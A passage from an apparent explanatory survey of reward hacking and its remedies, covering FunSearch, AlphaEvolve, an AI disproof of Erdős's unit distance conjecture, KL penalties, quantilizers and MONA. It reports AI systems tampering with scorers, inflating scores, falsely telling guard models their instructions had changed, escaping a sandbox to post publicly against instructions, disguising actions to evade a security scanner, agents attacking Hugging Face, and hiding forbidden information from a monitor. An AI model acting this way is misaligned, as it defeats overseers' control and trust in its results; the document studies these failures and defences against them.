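The late version's behavior therefore depended far more on the preferences attributed to the grader. In 14 programming tests, where the documents described preferences about harmless matters such as quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more often, on average, as training went on. Its sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the versions tested were not finished products, so these figures do not show how often the released o3 sided with the grader.

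Learning exploits seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, before and after training it to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Because the researchers trained the model to cheat deliberately, the result shows that cheating can produce reward-seeking, but not that it caused the increase in o3.

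*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, but it is some evidence that such training does not always produce reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common than others. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough.

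The softmax rule from the first section gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a model trains equally on E environments. In each one, it can use a habit specific to that environment, which it tries with probability h, or a general strategy, which it tries with probability g. Both earn the same reward. The specific habit gains ground only in its own environment, so its average gain per attempt is proportional to h/E. The general strategy gains in all of them, at a rate proportional to g. It therefore grows faster at the start if

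E > h / g

If the model tries each specific habit 10% of the time and the general strategy once in 10,000 attempts, the general strategy has the advantage when there are more than 1,000 environments. This boundary is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and it is approximately straight in the toy model.

Using more varied training environments is a common remedy for exploits, because a trick that depends on one faulty test fails elsewhere. But variety may also replace many narrow exploits with a general tendency to seek reward. Doing the task as the user intended is a general strategy too, so variety would also favor it. However, if a model can fool the grader in 5% of the environments, reward-seeking earns more than honest work in those environments and may earn the same in the other 95%. Adding environments with the same share of faulty graders preserves this advantage, whereas repairing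 the graders reduces it.

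## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's long-running model: discoveries and broken limits from the same systems

The graders in the previous section compared a model's work with prepared answers or tests. For many open problems in mathematics, nobody knows the best answer, but a short program can measure how good a proposed answer is. Language models have made discoveries with such programs, and more recently by writing whole proofs. Some of the same systems have also tampered with their scores or acted outside their limits.

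### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) describes FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. FunSearch makes progress by keeping the best programs its language model writes and asking the model to improve on them, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Their main test was the cap set problem. In n dimensions, a point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. Eight dimensions contain 6,561 points, far too many to try every combination.

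The researchers wrote two parts by hand. An evaluator checks that a set is valid and counts its points. A skeleton program goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from a version that treats all points alike. FunSearch then repeats a loop:

1. It picks two stored programs, favoring high scores and short code, and shows them to the model in order of score.
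2. The model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program. FunSearch discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score.

FunSearch divides its programs into several separate populations, called islands, because keeping only the top programs would soon fill its store with near-copies, much as a policy gradient narrows a policy. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

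FunSearch used roughly a million samples from its language model to find a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Anyone can check this result independently with a short program. Two points determine the third on their line, so the program only has to compute the third point for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirm that it is not in the set.

Reading the programs also helped the researchers improve a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. Mathematicians measure this growth by the capacity, the value that c^(1/n) approaches as n grows, where c is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. The new set shows only that the capacity is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is below the earlier lower bound of 2.2180. The researchers therefore searched for related objects that describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. One of the resulting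 programs treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. When the researchers restricted the search to symmetric objects, the bound rose to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. The best upper bound is still 2.756.

Alex Novikov, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that programs also interfered with their own scoring. Some altered their inputs or shared variables. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected real ones, or triggered unusual cases that the code handled badly. In one task, the evaluator compared a program's output with a stored correct answer, and a program found that answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. Novikov suspects that searches over code are especially prone to this, because the evaluator has to run whatever the model writes. The 512-point result is not in doubt, because tampering with the scoring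 cannot produce a set that passes someone else's check.

### AlphaEvolve and its leaky verifiers

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of code instead of one short function. It needs thousands of model samples instead of millions, though from a stronger model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. They usually had it write programs that search for a good mathematical object rather than output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

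AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved it on several.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64-by-64 grid with no isosceles triangle (higher is better) | 110 | 112 |
| Largest "sofa" that fits through a three-dimensional corridor with two turns (higher is better) | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
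| Constant for sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a range (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |

Human advice improved AlphaEvolve's results. It found the 112 points after the researchers suggested a near-symmetry to look for, and it improved the constant in the last row only after they gave it code for a known construction. On another problem, it did much better as soon as they told it that a better construction existed. Georgiev and colleagues judge that it excels at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

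AlphaEvolve also exploited a flaw in its scoring code. The task in the first problem tried was to find a function with a high score, which the code calculated by estimating an integral numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function whose score was inflated by errors in this estimate. The flaw was noticed because the scores were impossibly high. An earlier theorem had shown that no function can score above 0.411, and the best known function scored 0.37, so a false score of 0.39 would have looked like a discovery.

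Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. For such a function, the quantity used for scoring changes linearly between multiples of the step width, so its lowest value must lie at one of a limited number of points. The computer can calculate that value without estimating an integral.

A logic puzzle shows how a bad grader can penalize the right answer. Three guards stand before three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees $110. But the guards were played by cheap language models that often misunderstood its convoluted questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried manipulating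 the guards, and eventually earned the full $110 by falsely telling them that new instructions had replaced their roles. The researchers had intended to test logic, but a perfect score was possible only by manipulating the guards.

In another case, the score was accurate but incomplete. The researchers asked for a way to tile an n-by-n grid that works for every n, but scored the programs only on values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all of those values, such as 2,112 tiles for n = 2025, but its results for other values were uneven.

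### A disproof of Erdős's conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount for arbitrarily large n.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, but had not built the model or any search system around it specifically for mathematics. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with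 the help of an AI programming tool.

The construction starts from complex numbers whose distance from zero is exactly 1. Adding such a number to a point gives another point one unit away, so a good arrangement has many of these numbers and contains most of the points they lead to. The grid uses the Gaussian integers, a + bi with whole a and b. The model used larger number systems and let their degree, 2f, grow without limit. In the simplified proof, the arrangement for a given f has n points, with

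n ≤ Bᶠ and twice the number of unit-distance pairs ≥ Aᶠ

A and B stay the same as f grows, and A is larger than B. The number of pairs is therefore at least half of n^(log A / log B), where the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. That amount is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the mathematicians' example, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised it to 0.014.

Most of the ideas were decades old. Number theorists already knew that suitable towers of number systems exist, and had used them to pack spheres and design codes. The new step was to let the degree grow in this problem. Most experts believed the conjecture and had little reason to look for a counterexample.

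### What the same model did in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and reported back when they met a barrier in their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

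In one evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It invented a schedule for reducing the learning rate toward the end of training, which it called PowerCool, and this led to a significant improvement. The model was told to post results only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which call for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive records cite it.

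In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then disguised what it was doing and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that this was to get around the scanner. Copying those solutions would have been a specification exploit. The GitHub upload, like ROME's cryptocurrency mining, was an unauthorized action that did not improve the result.

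OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long rollouts.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session, instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

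OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI does not report what share of the misaligned actions the safeguards caught, and notes that the model does not always repeat the same behavior in a replay. The test therefore gives some evidence that the monitor helps, but it is a weak guide to how much the monitor misses. OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

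That same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation rather than in training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

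### Trying many ideas, or not stopping

Breadth and persistence are two ways to spend the same effort. Suppose that a solution needs ten steps, and that each try at a step succeeds 30% of the time. An agent that starts again after every failure completes an attempt with a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A budget of 100 tries pays for about 70 such attempts, which have a combined chance of 0.04%. An agent that keeps its finished steps and allows itself up to ten tries at each one succeeds with a probability of

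(1 − 0.7¹⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

and uses at most the same 100 tries. Go-Explore gained from keeping its progress in a similar way. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the ten steps lead to a solution. If they lead nowhere, the persistent agent wastes its whole budget on one bad plan.

The same reasoning applies to a barrier. If it stops 99% of tries, a model that tries once gets through 1% of the time, but one that tries 100 times gets through 63% of the time. A sandbox that contained earlier models may therefore fail against a more persistent one, even if the new model is no better at any single try.

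| Result | How the search went | Main factor |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's cap set | about a million short programs | breadth |
| AlphaEvolve's constructions | thousands of programs, each improving on the best object so far | breadth, with saved progress |
| Disproof of Erdős's conjecture | one long line of reasoning | persistence |
| Upload to GitHub | an hour of attempts to leave the sandbox | persistence |
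| Attack on Hugging Face | hundreds of agents sharing results over several days | both |

Comments from the mathematicians who studied the Erdős proof support its place in the table. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that they were struck by the model's patience and focus. The few people who had looked for a counterexample would hardly have followed such a tedious path without some hint of success. Rybin's *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search* also points to a curve from OpenAI showing that the success rate rises as the model reasons for longer.

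Persistence is only part of the explanation. The model also had to consider a direction that most experts had dismissed, and OpenAI had tried the model on many problems before announcing a success. Such breadth can produce solutions even when each attempt is unlikely to work. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro, a publicly available model, solves a minor open problem in a single attempt 0.4% of the time, so trying 1,000 such problems once each should yield about four solutions.

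A later experiment combined the two approaches. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) ran many agents, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the unit distance problem for 15 rounds without internet access. It carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next, and independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's argument. A model doesn't have to find the whole argument in a single run if the system keeps a record of what has failed.

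Among these systems, only AlphaEvolve provides a controlled comparison between running many search threads and running a few for longer. Georgiev and colleagues ran it on one problem with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. More threads beat the earlier record sooner, but a few threads running for longer used fewer calls to the language model in total. Runs that sometimes used a weaker model could also do better than runs that used only the strongest one, perhaps because the weaker model made more varied suggestions. These experiments measured discoveries and not exploits, so they cannot show whether using many threads or running a few for longer is riskier.

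### Proof checkers as graders

A computer can also check a proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or models write a proof in full detail, and a small core program tests every step against fixed logical rules. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into 14,831 lines of Lean. Its only gaps are two theorems from earlier work, which the translation assumes without proof. Another team's version, about 33,000 lines long, relies on the same two theorems.

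Lean's proof checker leaves less room for exploits because a proof must cover every case in the theorem. Software tests cover only some inputs, and AlphaEvolve's faulty scorer only estimated an integral, so a wrong answer could pass either one. If Lean's rules are consistent and its core program has no bugs, it will not accept a proof of a false statement, however long the search lasts. Dharna and colleagues caution that a proof checker can still become part of the environment that an optimizer exploits, for instance if the agent can alter the surrounding software.

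Lean cannot check whether a theorem is stated as intended. The correct statement is that there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) unit-distance pairs. If someone reversed the order and wrote that for infinitely many n there is some δ > 0 with this property, δ could shrink as n grows, and ordinary grids would be enough to prove the statement. Nine points in a 3-by-3 grid have 12 unit-distance pairs, which is about 9^1.13, and larger grids also work, with δ approaching zero. Lean would accept this proof, although it has no bearing on the conjecture.

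Leaving a condition out of the formal statement can do as much damage. If the statement does not require the points to be distinct, an agent can put half of them in one place and the other half one unit away. This gives n²/4 pairs at unit distance, which for large n is far more than any arrangement of distinct points can have. An agent rewarded for accepted proofs would probably find this trick long before it found a tower of number systems.

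A wrongly stated assumption is worse still, because a false assumption can make anything provable. *Beyond the Library* therefore compared the two outside theorems with the original sources by hand. People still have to check the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions, but the computer can check the thousands of lines of proof.

Proof checkers are also harder to learn from than AlphaEvolve's scores. A proof either passes or fails, so an agent that never completes one receives no reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge. For this reason, Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered proofs outside FunSearch's scope. Many arguments are too hard to formalize. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, and two other AI systems proved it correct and translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were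 too difficult to translate, so the researchers checked them by hand.

Even a perfect proof checker evaluates only the finished proof. If an agent copied a valid proof from another system's private files, Lean would still accept it. Someone would have to examine what the agent did during the rollout to detect the copying.

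## MONA and KL penalties: keeping the agent within what people foresee

Few tasks have a grader as strict as a proof checker, and developers cannot always repair a faulty reward. They can instead limit how far the agent's behavior moves from what people expect. The most common limit is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. MONA, a newer method from Google DeepMind, rewards each step only if an overseer judges in advance that it looks worthwhile. Neither method requires anyone to describe the exploit beforehand.

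### What the penalty charges for

For a prompt x and a response y, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, β is the penalty's weight, and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the agent's policy matches the reference policy, and it grows as the agent favors responses that the reference rarely gives. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers add a KL penalty because a policy trained only on a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors. The training software usually spreads the penalty over the tokens of the response and gives the reward at the end.

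If an agent always takes an action that the reference policy takes once in 10,000 attempts, as with Move 37, the KL divergence is about 9.2 nats. The penalty is then 0.92 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.09 at a weight of 0.01. With AlphaGo's rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a move that raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points adds 0.2 to the expected reward. This gain exceeds the penalty at the lower weight but not at the higher one. The same is true of an equally rare exploit that adds 0.2 to the reward.

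The best policy under the penalty has the same form as in safe-support Q-learning. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that this policy gives each response a probability proportional to the reference's probability times exp(r/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. In the first section's example, the reference uses an exploit once in 1,000 rollouts and a novel strategy once in 10,000. If both earn 1 point more than ordinary behavior and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of each, relative to ordinary behavior, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The best policy then uses the exploit 87% of the time and the novel strategy 9% of the time. The exploit is still ten times as likely as the novel strategy, which would have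 to earn 0.23 points more than the exploit to be used as often.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) objects that this distance has no direct connection to how dangerous a policy is or how hard it is to supervise. The right weight for the penalty is also hard to choose when nobody can see the exploit. Some recipes for training against automatic graders drop the penalty, and others, such as ProRL, periodically replace the reference policy. If an action's probability has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 by the time of a replacement, a policy that always takes that action is only 4.6 nats from the new reference.

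### Over-optimized reward models

The classic measurements come from a time when most such training used a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can improve against an imperfect reward model before the real quality of its answers declines. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers using its "gold" scores, trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained policies against the proxies.

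The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling

d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. With hypothetical values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers, and is back where it started at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

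Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. A larger policy started out better but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. An explicit KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work has mostly agreed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that gave scores without reasoning first. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. How the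 decline depends on the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied that amount without finding an explicit law for its effect.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that how well a KL penalty works depends largely on how often the reward is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are rare enough (light-tailed), loosening the penalty lets the best policy's usefulness grow without limit. If they are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model.

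For example, suppose the reference policy writes a certain text with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, and a faulty reward gives that text a million points. A policy that writes it once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference gains 1,000 points on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.09 nats. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they expect that future sources of reward might not be.

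### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The reference policy limits how well a KL penalty can work. For a language model, that policy imitates the people who wrote its training text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the imitation and still do things those people never would.

Suppose a careful person never takes a certain action, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by this measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. An agent that always takes that action is only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

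The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each hypothesis, another makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts whatever gets the most reward. Data from before the event fit both equally well, so more such data cannot favor the first. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator still gives such hypotheses about a millionth of the total weight. An agent can then pursue reward after the event for a total KL penalty of at most 14 nats, however safely the person behaved in the past. More training data helps only by including simple events that would otherwise be unprecedented, and this raises the penalty extremely slowly.

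Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of this in a real model. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student, and the language model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference. The reward was a small classifier's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies were. They capped the divergence over a whole 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats, rather than penalizing each nat.

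With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its allowance in the first few turns. After several silences, the original Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the remaining allowance. With 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only part of the time. Another language model judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

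A cap of 10 nats seems to permit only what would happen in at least one in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, real conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They also found that longer conversations under the same total cap had at least as large a share of silent turns, although the average divergence per token was lower. A low divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that an agent is behaving normally.

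The experiment supports the claim that once an agent has incurred the KL penalty for switching to simple, unusual behavior, it can continue that behavior with little further penalty. The theorem also requires that the best way to earn reward is usually simple, which the experiment does not show. The experiment covers only a few training runs, and real language models are not ideal imitators.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. If three plausible models give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and no agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an agent's KL divergence from the person is no greater than its divergence from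 the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues concede that any method for avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks human-like actions by their estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

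A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of human-like actions (q = 1%) makes any one action at most 100 times as likely as it was among human-like actions. The expected amount of any harm can therefore rise by at most a factor of 1/q, even if nobody has thought of that harm. If human-like trading causes a crash once in a million attempts, this quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000.

The next table compares the two methods for an action that the reference policy takes once in 10,000 attempts and that earns 1 point more than any other action.

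| Method | How often the agent takes the action |
|---|---|
| KL penalty, weight 0.2 | 1.5% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 69% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | nearly 100% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, top 0.1% | 10% |

If the reward overstated the action's value a thousandfold, the quantilizer's figures would stay the same, but under any of the three KL penalties the agent would choose the action almost every time. However, a quantilizer also limits how often the agent takes a brilliant action, however valuable it is.

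The guarantee weakens if a designer applies the method separately to each step. With q = 10%, a ten-step plan could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Choosing the whole plan at once avoids this, but requires a distribution of human-like plans. Farquhar and colleagues add that q and the right distribution are difficult to choose. If that distribution comes from an imitator, the quantilizer also inherits the imitator's mistakes, though it can multiply their probability by at most 1/q.

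### Approval in place of outcomes

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, does not measure how unusual a step is. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that come after it. Under MONA, the agent trains on one step at a time, and the reward for taking action a in state s is

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer may study the step at length or ask the agent to explain it, but must not base the approval on what happened afterwards.

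Suppose an agent can disable a sensor, which gives a reward of −0.1, and then collect an undeserved reward of 1 on the next step. Ordinary training credits the first step with 0.9. MONA credits it with −0.1 plus the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no reason to disable the sensor gives none. Training therefore discourages the step even if the overseer never suspected the trick. The agent may still find the exploit while exploring, but the later reward no longer reinforces the step that made it possible.

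MONA works only against exploits that need more than one step. If a single action fools the overseer, MONA will reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single actions are easier to judge, and they advise designers to make steps small enough that no single step can do unacceptable harm.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality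 tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The correct decision was always to approve Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and the applicant's cash flow indicated the same decision in 70% of cases. The agent first summarized the application, with a penalty for any reference to nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

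The MONA agent scored roughly that. The ordinary agent scored nearly perfectly, and its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it rarely explored doing so openly.

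The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera then ended the attempt. The agent could push in both boxes if it first blocked the camera with one of them. MONA agents learned to push in only one box. Blocking the camera became more common when Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimize over more future steps. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed to optimize over more steps to do the task well.

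In one version of the training, the agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behavior. MONA can therefore undo an exploit the agent has already learned, as well as steer exploration away from one it hasn't found.

The approval has to be independent of outcomes. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model made when it finished the job. The agent again learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary, because the tone influenced the frozen copy too. A prediction market could fail in a similar way, since traders might foresee a high reward without caring how the agent would get it.

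Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original team's released data and then tried a learned overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the released data, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that mostly fails at the task has little chance to exploit it, so this run does not show that a learned overseer is safe. It also does not show that a learned overseer makes the agent incompetent, since longer training might have helped.

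### The price of foresight

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA would probably not learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value surprised people. A plan whose early steps look like mistakes gets no approval, whether it is a useful new strategy or an exploit.

The restriction is looser than imitation because the overseer only has to recognize a good step, not think of it first. An unusual step with an obvious advantage therefore gets full approval, whereas a KL penalty would lower its reward because it is rare. If the approval for each step equals the return an expert could expect by taking over afterward, perfect MONA training produces a policy at least as good as the expert. If the overseer has perfect foresight, it produces the best possible policy.

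Farquhar, Lindner and Shah reply in a blog post, also called *MONA*, that the loss is probably worth accepting for sufficiently superhuman systems. When people cannot understand a plan, they cannot tell whether it is excellent or merely scores well. For the systems of early 2025, the paper recommended better monitoring instead, because the possible harm was limited. That advice looks less sound after the multi-step attack on Hugging Face.

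The experiments provide little evidence about how much MONA would reduce performance in ordinary use. In the loan task, the ordinary agent earned its extra reward by using nationality, which the designers did not want. In the programming task, MONA improved real performance. None of the three tasks was designed to include an excellent plan that the overseer would reject, so the experiments could not measure how much performance is lost when MONA rules out such a plan.

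A fairer test might be to train one Go program on a weaker player's opinion of each move, without using game results, and compare it with another trained on wins. In the comments on the blog post, a member of the team agrees that it would be useful to test tasks that weren't chosen for their exploits next, but adds that the core team has moved on to other work.

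## Telling discoveries from exploits while training is under way

MONA and KL penalties prevent exploits by limiting unexpected behavior, so they also make discoveries less likely. Developers could instead let the agent explore freely and check whether each new strategy is a discovery or an exploit. They would have to do this during training, because each further update reinforces whatever has earned a high reward.

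### When a higher score can mean worse behavior

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition of the problem. They compare the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, with the proxy reward used in training. J(π) is the expected return of policy π. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

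J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement when measured by the proxy, but it lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the designers. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the designers prefer two clean rooms to one.

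This robot always cleans the same rooms, but a learning agent usually picks its actions according to probabilities. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of policies that includes all small variations of some policy. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives all policies the same score. This result still holds when the set is limited to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

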